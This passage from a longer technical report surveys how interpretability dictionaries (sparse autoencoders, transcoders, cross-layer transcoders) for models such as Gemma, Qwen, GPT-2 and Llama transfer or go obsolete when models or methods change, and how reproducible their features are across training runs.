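Neuron descriptions would still become obsolete when the model is replaced. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the neuron with the same number in an unrelated model could do anything. Fine-tuning may be less of a problem, since Shone and Dunlap found that it reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. A new model needs new descriptions, but no dictionary has to be trained first. Because neurons keep their numbers within a model, a better way of describing them would improve the old descriptions without requiring a new set of units.

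## Separating the effect of a new model from that of a new method

A new model creates more work under any method, since even someone who interprets individual neurons has to start again. The amount of work depends on how different the new model is. An existing dictionary often needs only a small correction to fit a chat version of the same model, while a new generation needs a new dictionary.

### From a base model to its chat version

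A feature's encoder computes e · x + b, where e is the feature's detector direction and x is the activation. If fine-tuning moves the activation from x to x + δ, the encoder's output changes by e · δ. In the earlier three-feature example, a concept of strength 3 gave x = (3, 0) and a feature value of 2.5. If fine-tuning moves this activation to (3.2, 0.4), the feature's value rises to 2.7, the other two features stay inactive, and the squared error rises only from 0.25 to 0.41.

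In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on the chat version. They trained one SAE on the middle layer of each version of Mistral-7B, an open model. The chat model's prediction loss rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with reconstructions from its own SAE and to 1.80 with those from the base model's SAE. But the base SAE did less well on other measures, using 126 active features per token instead of 101 and explaining 61 percent of the variance instead of 69 percent.

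These figures exclude unusually large activations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total and which the base SAE could not reconstruct. To fix this, Kissane and colleagues trained the base SAE further on 5 million tokens. It then performed about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, though they did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

On Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues also found that base SAEs looked better by prediction loss than by variance explained. They suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a base SAE could score well on loss and still miss the features a researcher studying chat behavior wants.

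When Google DeepMind's SAEs did badly at detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues were concerned that the training data might be a cause. The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on the chat model's activations, but on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. The team tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data only, and fine-tuning the existing SAEs on chat data. Both improved the probes, with no significant difference between them, so the team recommended fine-tuning because it was easier. Resetting some features before fine-tuning, so they could learn chat concepts, made no clear difference to the probes and seemed to make the features harder to interpret.

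OpenAI's researchers relied on this kind of transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which uses an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to study conversations with fine-tuned versions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measures the effects of fine-tuning by applying the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs before and after it, so any change in the feature values must come from the model. But if fine-tuning moves the activations far enough, the feature labels may no longer be accurate.

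Sparse autoencoders sometimes fail to transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Kissane and colleagues found that transfer did not work on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also concludes that success depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

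A more extreme failure comes from Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model. The measure used there is

variance explained = 1 − (squared error / total variance)

so an SAE that always guessed the average activation would score 0. On the chat model, atawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, measured scores of −1008, −268 and −69 for the base SAEs at three layers. At layer 7, the squared error was therefore about 1,000 times the variance. Further training on about 25 million tokens raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. That is one person's result, from a single training run per layer. Still, 25 million tokens is only 2.5 percent of the billion used to train the base SAEs, so even a complete failure was cheap to repair.

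### From one generation to the next

Developers usually train a new generation of models from new random weights, so a concept can end up along any direction. In the small example, the concept that used to produce (3, 0) might now produce (0, 3). The dictionary's second feature would then have the value 2.5, and the reconstruction would be as good as before, but that feature's label would be wrong. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, the reconstruction would normally be bad too.

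The activation width often changes as well, for example from 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B to 1,152 in Gemma 3 1B, and a dictionary accepts only one width. Chen and colleagues use a linear map between models, which only partly solves this. A linear map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. The transferred SAE can't reconstruct variation in the other 1,280, which helps explain why it performs poorly without further training.

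Even models of equal width can have layers that don't correspond one to one. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two generations of Alibaba's open models, both have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, but the first has 36 layers and the second has 32. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite that covers both generations, the Qwen Team trained separate SAEs for each model.

Findings about individual features don't carry over from one model to another either. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a search for features that control translation in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model, 22 features recurred under four different search settings, but only one improved an automatic score of translation quality in most of the 23 language configurations tested. That feature was 5717 in layer 10 for Gemma 2 and 2456 in layer 20 for Gemma 3, and the researchers had to search each suite separately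 to find them.

For at least one labelling tool, a new dictionary for the same model is less disruptive than a new model. The model that writes feature labels in *SAEVerbalizer* was trained on a dictionary of 262,000 features for Gemma 3 27B. It also worked on a 65,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 3 27B without further training, but it needed a separately trained adapter for each of the 1B and 4B models. Both 27B dictionaries are SAEs, however, so this doesn't show that the tool would still work with transcoders.

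### New methods on an unchanged model

GPT-2 small is the longest-running case of an unchanged model. OpenAI released it in 2019, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six sets of SAEs for it from December 2023 to July 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on it in June 2024. In 2025, Goodfire and the researchers behind the joint study of attribution graphs both released CLTs for it. According to Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), that study tested eleven types of transcoder across several models. The latest additions on Neuronpedia's page, from November 2026, are the model's own neurons and a method called ICA Lens.

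So methods can change many times without a new model. But people who use GPT-2 small are rarely interested in the model itself. They use it because training on it takes little compute and earlier work had already explained some of its circuits, which is why Goodfire chose the "greater-than" task. Researchers were still using it to check new software in March 2026, when *CLT-Forge* reproduced earlier CLT results on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. An old dictionary for GPT-2 small therefore loses little value when a better language model appears, because nobody was using it to study current models. The case is good evidence that methods change independently of models, but we can't infer much from it about how much new models matter to other users.

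Gemma 2 2B is more informative, because it was a current model when Google DeepMind released its suite, Gemma Scope, in July 2024. Matryoshka SAEs for it followed in April 2025. In August, about five months after Gemma 3 came out, Lin announced open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers still trained a demanding new kind of dictionary on the older model, probably in part because the software for attribution graphs already supported it. That software first used Gemma Scope's transcoders, so a new method made part of an old suite more useful.

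### An unchanged method on new models

The reverse case is harder to find among large suites, but Chanin's SAEs come close. For *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, he trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. All of them have 32,768 features and the same five nested dictionary sizes, and each was trained on 750 million tokens. The release therefore applies the same newer method to two old models and a new one.

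Chanin later extended the approach to a third generation, Gemma 4, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page lists his SAEs in June 2026. The Gemma 4 E4B SAEs, which atawfeek adapted, are also Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK, but they have different dictionary sizes and more active features. The new model was the main reason to train again in this line of work.

*Qwen-Scope* is a larger example, with 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven models (three from the Qwen3 generation and four from Qwen3.5). The Qwen Team trained all of them with TopK and the same auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used in 2024. It did so more than a year after Google DeepMind decided to deprioritize SAE research, when Matryoshka SAEs were also available. The team used the SAEs to work on its own models. For example, it stopped a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer by suppressing a feature for Chinese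 text. At least one major developer therefore still found the older method worth training on new models.

*Qwen-Scope* can now lose value because researchers move to newer models. In November 2026, Goodfire tested neurons on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later version of a model in the suite. *Qwen-Scope* has no dictionaries for this version, so anyone who wants them has to train them, even if they are happy with TopK.

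### Gemma Scope 2, where both changed

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025. It covers ten Gemma 3 models, with a base and a chat version at each of five sizes.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with SAEs on every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| SAE training | JumpReLU | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and a penalty on frequent features |
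| Transcoders | One set | Every layer of every model, with and without skip connections |
| Dictionaries spanning several layers | None | CLTs for the 270M and 1B models, crosscoders on four layers of each size |
| Chat models | A few SAEs for the 9B model | Chat versions of all sizes, fine-tuned from the base dictionaries |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

McDougall and colleagues trained over a trillion parameters in total and stored about five times as much data as for the first suite, but they trained CLTs only for the two smallest models. Skipping inactive features made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, but they still had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

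The team also changed how it controls sparsity. Instead of charging for every active feature, the new penalty pulls L0 toward a chosen target L*:

penalty = λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²

If the target is 50, an L0 of 40 is penalized as much as an L0 of 60. A further penalty eliminated all features active on more than 10 percent of tokens. The team had studied the problem of such frequently active features in its March 2025 update.

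But much of the method stayed the same. McDougall and colleagues kept the JumpReLU design and the same three sites in each layer, and describe the training procedure as largely unchanged. Google DeepMind also emphasizes the models more than the method in its accounts. Its technical announcement lists the more advanced model family as the first key feature, followed by the fuller coverage and the focus on chat models. Matryoshka training comes up only later, as a way to reduce feature absorption. Wider coverage of newer models seems to have been the main motive, though the new method may have been one too.

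A team can deprioritize research on a method and still supply it to users. This team had already deprioritized SAE research when it produced such a large suite, but the decision covered only research on improving SAEs, and in the announcement the team said it hoped the tools would still be useful to others. In the technical paper, the team likewise describes itself as interested in using SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behavior, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

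Gemma Scope 2 may not have a successor for some time. Gemma 4 is already in use, but in November 2026 the only Google DeepMind suites on Neuronpedia were the two Gemma Scope suites. The Gemma 4 SAEs on the site came from Chanin.

### Anthropic's tools and the four combinations

At Anthropic, models and methods have often changed together. Lindsey and colleagues mention SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the move from SAEs to CLTs coincided with a change of model. Anthropic's researchers then kept using Haiku as the methods changed, applying residual-stream SAEs to it in July 2025 and natural language autoencoders in 2026. By then they were also using the autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6.

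This is evidence about how researchers choose tools, not what users lose, because Anthropic has not released its dictionaries for Claude. Its researchers can also train a new tool on any Claude model, while people outside the company depend on whichever open models someone has already trained tools for.

The table sorts the cases by what changed.

| | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | A new training run with another random seed | GPT-2 small: SAEs, transcoders, CLTs, neurons. Gemma 2 2B: JumpReLU SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, CLTs. Claude 3.5 Haiku: CLTs, residual-stream SAEs, natural language autoencoders |
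| **New model** | Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs: Gemma 2, 3 and 4. *Qwen-Scope*: Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Gemma Scope to Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic: SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet to CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Retraining with the same model and method gives a useful baseline, because this alone changes many features. In one test on Llama 3 8B, about 30 percent of features matched between two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Any retraining therefore loses some labels, so a new model or method does not explain the whole loss. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries that differ only in their seed, so its users can measure this baseline.

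When only the method changes, the old dictionary still works on its model, and users can decide whether the improvement is worth the switch. But the old dictionary is useless for a new model generation, however good the method was, so people who need the new model lose all of the dictionary's value, while those who are happy with the old model lose almost nothing.

### Why the two changes tend to come together

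A publisher has to train a new suite for a new model anyway, so adopting a new method then adds the least compute. Suppose training a suite takes 100 units of compute with the old method and 150 with the new one, roughly the increase in training time that Bussmann and colleagues reported for Matryoshka SAEs. A publisher who already has a suite for the old model would need the full 150 to improve it. A suite for a new model takes at least 100 with either method, so the better method adds only 50. If the publisher would use up to 80 units for the improvement, the new method will appear only when the new model does. Labels strengthen this effect, because a new model needs new labels whichever method the publisher picks.

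If users leave the old suite after a new model and a new method come out on the same day, researchers can't tell from download counts which change made them leave.

Gemma Scope fits this pattern. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma 3 but did not release a Matryoshka version of its Gemma 2 suite. Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 cover only the residual stream, and he did not tune their settings much. Feature absorption was apparently not serious enough to justify redoing the whole suite for Gemma 2, although the team's declining interest in SAEs may also have influenced the decision.

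Methods that need little or no training should be less subject to the confound. In November 2026, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, including GPT-2 small. There was no dictionary to train, so nobody had to wait for a new model.

The choice of model can also affect how useful a method looks. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections did not improve attribution graphs made with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, but McDougall and colleagues found that they improved graphs made with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 1B. The comparison is loose, since the GPT-2 result rests on 260 prompts and the published Gemma graph on one. But if the difference is real, a publisher can't use a method's value on an old test model to predict how much it will add on a new one, and can't neatly divide the loss between the model and the method.

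The ARENA course's planned switch to Gemma Scope 2 is the best clue about users. The course was evidently still using the 2024 SAEs in December 2025, eight months after Chanin had released Matryoshka SAEs, a better method, for the same models. It planned to switch only once a suite offered both a better method and newer models. This suggests that the newer models prompted the switch, but Gemma Scope 2 also had transcoders on every layer, a tutorial and Google DeepMind's support, any of which could have led to it.

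Chanin's release would allow a cleaner test of quality. Comparing his SAEs with Gemma Scope's on Gemma 2 2B, at the same width and L0, would mostly isolate the effect of the method. Comparing his SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with his SAEs for Gemma 3 1B would hold the method fixed, although the newer model is also smaller. Explaining why people switch would instead require a survey of users, or download figures from months when only the model or only the method had changed.

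## What stays useful after the method changes

A new method can make an old suite more useful. The best example is a single set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a part of Gemma Scope that attracted little attention at first. Lieberum and colleagues listed it last among the downloads on the suite's landing page and left it out of the full table of weights. About nine months after the upload, its download page, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, had two likes.

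In May 2025 Anthropic released its public tool for making attribution graphs, which map how features combine to produce one answer. The tool first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and its Gemma graphs used the Gemma Scope transcoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that they designed the tool to work with transcoders from any library because training dictionaries takes a lot of compute and many libraries already supported that training.

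In their replication report later that year, Lindsey and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. That total covers every supported model, so we can't tell how many used Gemma Scope. But people could choose Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page and make graphs without installing anything.

The transcoders had not improved, and it was unclear whether they were better than SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that published comparisons of the two at the same site differ on which is more faithful at a given sparsity. The transcoders became more valuable because a new method required transcoders and happened to work with per-layer ones as well as CLTs. The method doesn't use SAEs, so the hundreds of SAEs that make up most of Gemma Scope gained no value from it.

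### What happens to each part of a suite

A dictionary's weights still work on the model they were trained on, but researchers using a new method rarely need them. The weights remain useful for studying the method that produced them. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons.

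Feature labels are usually the first part of a suite to become outdated, because they belong to numbered features that a new dictionary doesn't have. They can still be reused as training data. *SAEVerbalizer*, for example, trained a labelling model on an existing suite's features and labels. Neuronpedia makes this kind of reuse easier because, as Lin and Chanin point out, people can download its labels in bulk.

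Some transcoder labels might also remain useful after a switch to neurons. In the Gemma 3 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, features that match a neuron make up only 3.6 percent of the dictionary for the 1B model and 17.7 percent for the 27B model. But in late layers they account for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activity, so someone moving to neurons could copy the labels that cover most of the activity there. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test this, and the copied labels might be too narrow, because these features are typically active only about a third as often as the matching neurons.

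The pipelines that write and score labels keep their value much better. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for explaining neurons with a language model, and Smith and colleagues used much the same procedure for SAEs. A language model labels a feature from sample texts, then uses the label to estimate how strongly the feature responds to other texts. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. The procedure needs only texts and activation values, so it works equally well for neurons, SAEs and transcoders.

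Training code needs more changes, but many of its components carry over. Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs with JumpReLU and TopK, both designed for SAEs. As with SAEs, TopK left many features dead, and the same auxiliary loss helped.

Loading libraries also remain useful. SAELens loads the 2024 dictionaries and, according to the instructions on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, the Gemma Scope 2 ones. Users call the same function and change only the names of the release and the dictionary. A package page for Anthropic's graph tool, *circuit-tracer*, also lists transcoders for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 20B alongside the original Gemma Scope set.

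Old dictionaries can also stay online next to their successors. In 2026 Neuronpedia still had pages for the features of a 2025 CLT for Gemma 2 2B, under a menu that also offered natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. The old material is still useful for teaching. In its Gemma Scope 2 demo, Neuronpedia recommends that newcomers start with the 2024 demo because it is easier.

Evaluation tasks probably stay useful the longest, because researchers can run them on any kind of unit. For example, Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment became one of the tests in SAEBench. Shabalin and Piotrowski reused Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks to compare eight transcoders with the models' own neurons, and the neurons did at least as well on every model.

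But a task designed for one kind of unit can mislead researchers who apply it to another. The transcoders did better than neurons mainly at detecting particular two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more of these. Neurons still scored well, with an average AUROC of 0.988. They then checked whether each chosen unit was active on its phrase in the text that activated it most. This held for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder features but almost none with neurons, so a neuron could score well on a phrase without representing it.

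Findings about a model should in principle survive any change of method, and some have. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the position in a line of text, which helps the model predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at eight similar features in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, and seven followed the activity of a single neuron. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in published transcoders, and removing their contribution cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

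The details of a circuit are less likely to survive. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) studies how Gemma 2 2B recalls facts that depend on the year. For one question about a basketball championship, it also traces the circuit with SAEs. The SAE circuit had many of the same representations of time, but nothing in early layers such as 4 to 7, where the transcoders had features for years. One question is very little evidence, but Goodfire found something similar on the "greater-than" task, where a CLT and the model's neurons led to different explanations of the same behavior.

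### Finding faults in data

An old SAE can also help someone who has no interest in the model it describes. Smith and colleagues call this use dataset debugging. They run the examples in a labelled dataset through the model and calculate each feature's average value for both classes. Then they check what the features with the largest differences between the classes respond to.

In an early version of their harmful-intent experiment, the researchers found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones, from HarmBench, were all instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless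 they had read through the data by hand.

The fault was in the prompts rather than in Gemma 2, so the SAE used to check a dataset doesn't have to come from the model the dataset is meant for. Smith and colleagues suggest using Gemma 2 and its SAEs to check a dataset before training something on a larger model. They don't report trying this, but it should work for faults like this one, because a question mark is in the text whichever model processes it.

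An old suite is less reliable for showing that a dataset has no faults, because the older model may not represent the pattern that matters, and feature absorption can hide it. Researchers can also find such faults without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues did so by reading the passages of ordinary text on which a linear probe scored highest.

### Whether the same features come back

If features reappeared in each new dictionary, researchers could transfer the labels by matching the features. Researchers usually count two features as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never come this close. But the threshold is not strict, because it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions.

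In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that about 30 percent of features matched between random seeds on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and Delisle and Tan (2026) compared seeds on ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead varied the size of the dictionary and the training data.

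| Study | What differed | Features per dictionary | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | 16,384 | About 75% on average |
| Delisle and Tan | Seed | Four times the activation's length | 44–68% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski (transcoders) | Seed | 32,000 | About 30% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski (transcoders) | Seed | 1 million | About 2% |
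| Peng and colleagues | Size | 4,096, against five larger dictionaries | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training data | 16,384 | 26–59% |

These results conflict less than they appear to from the percentages alone. Thirty percent of Paulo and Belrose's dictionary is about 39,000 features, while 70 percent of Peng and colleagues' smallest dictionary in the table is only about 2,900. The effect of size is most direct in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, where going from 32,000 features to 1 million raised the number of shared features from 9,800 to 22,000 but sharply lowered the percentage. Larger dictionaries mostly add features that aren't shared. The percentages also depend on the matching rule, since Shabalin and Piotrowski required the encoder directions to match as well.

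Peng and colleagues offer a theory of which features return. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sort these from most to least common, and let p_i be the fraction of texts in which feature i is active. Under some conditions on the data, a well-trained dictionary with m features is guaranteed to recover feature i if

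p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + …)

where C is a constant and the sum covers everything less common than the m-th feature. Suppose the three most common features have frequencies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the rest add up to 0.1, and C is 2. A dictionary of three features needs a frequency of at least 0.2, so it recovers all three. With only two features, the sum is 0.4 and the required frequency is 0.8, so the theory guarantees nothing. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

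To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, and common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while principal components, a simpler way to find directions in the data, shared at most 15 percent.

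Broad features also tended to survive alongside narrow ones in the largest dictionaries. Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in their larger dictionaries, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. In one example, the feature for words starting with "a" got worse and then recovered as the dictionary grew, but this dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many active features as the largest.

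Gerasimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The stable features were active more than twice as often. They also mattered more for reconstructing activations and predicting text, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to compensate. Labels for unstable features more often described fragments of words or punctuation. GPT-5 could use the labels to classify features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy, so a user could probably guess which labels are worth trying to transfer.

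But the features that look most important are not always stable across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much switching each one off hurt the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was a few extremely large activation values, which in some models put almost all the variance along one direction, and an SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways.

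Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (6, 0, 0). One SAE might use features along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 5, so that their second components cancel. Another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) at the same strength. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but none of their features match. Switching off any one of these features leaves a vector such as (3, 4, 0), which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

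Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of the top 50 features that matched to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The problem varies across suites. In Gemma 2, where the dominant direction is weaker, the most important features matched more often than the rest even without this step.

An L1 penalty also helps, because in the example it would be 6 for a single feature along (1, 0, 0) but 10 for either pair. For every model Delisle and Tan tested, at least 95 percent of the top 50 features matched between runs of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU often did far worse. Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU SAEs more stable overall. The oldest suites, which lost the most value because of poor reconstruction, may therefore have had some of the most repeatable features.

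Training on less data could also make labels harder to transfer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features keep getting more reproducible with more training data, but that measures of how well an SAE functions respond differently. A publisher who stops training once the usual scores level off may therefore get less reproducible features.

None of this shows that labels will survive a real change of method. Peng and colleagues used only TopK SAEs and did not test ordinary chat or text-generating models. Features from a small dictionary are also more likely to have matches in a larger one because there are more candidates. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the transcoder features shared between seeds were copies of neurons, except in the largest dictionary, where just under half were. Most of a transcoder's stable features may therefore be ones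 that a researcher could have read from the model without the transcoder.

A publisher could make labels more durable by training several dictionaries from different seeds and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE this way, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But this requires several training runs, and a feature that recurs across seeds may still not reappear under a different method.

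### Evidence of continued use

There appears to be no public record of how use of either Gemma Scope suite has changed over time. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for the landing page where McDougall and colleagues introduce Gemma Scope 2, and that page holds no weights. The 7,000 graphs are a single total, so they don't show a trend either.

The publishers have given only general descriptions of how the first suite was used. When McDougall and colleagues announced the second suite, they credited the first with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying secrets stored in a model, and on training safer models. In the technical paper, they cited a "surge of recent work using SAEs" as a reason for making another suite. They did not give a count of papers in either document.

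Some researchers were still using the 2024 suite in 2026. *Steering LLMs?* tests its SAEs, and *Recurrence Is Not Enough* searches them for translation features. The study of time-dependent facts in Gemma 2 2B probably uses the suite's transcoders, since the circuit-tracer package page lists no other per-layer set for that model. These papers can't show whether use of the suite was rising or falling.

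Monthly downloads since July 2024, with separate figures for the SAEs and the transcoders, would be much more informative. The figures need to be separate because Gemma 3 and Google DeepMind's announcement about SAEs both came out in March 2025, so a fall in total downloads that spring could be due to either. It would be better to compare the SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. If transcoder downloads rose after May 2025 while SAE downloads fell, a change of model could not explain the difference.

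Google's download counter would still miss much of the use. The graph tool gets the Gemma Scope transcoders from a copy under another account, and people who make graphs on Neuronpedia don't download anything. The figures would have to include downloads of that copy and use on Neuronpedia. Researchers would also need a count of papers by year, sorted by which dictionaries each one used and whether it used them to study the model or to test the method. Citation counts alone would exaggerate use, because many papers cite Gemma Scope without opening its files.
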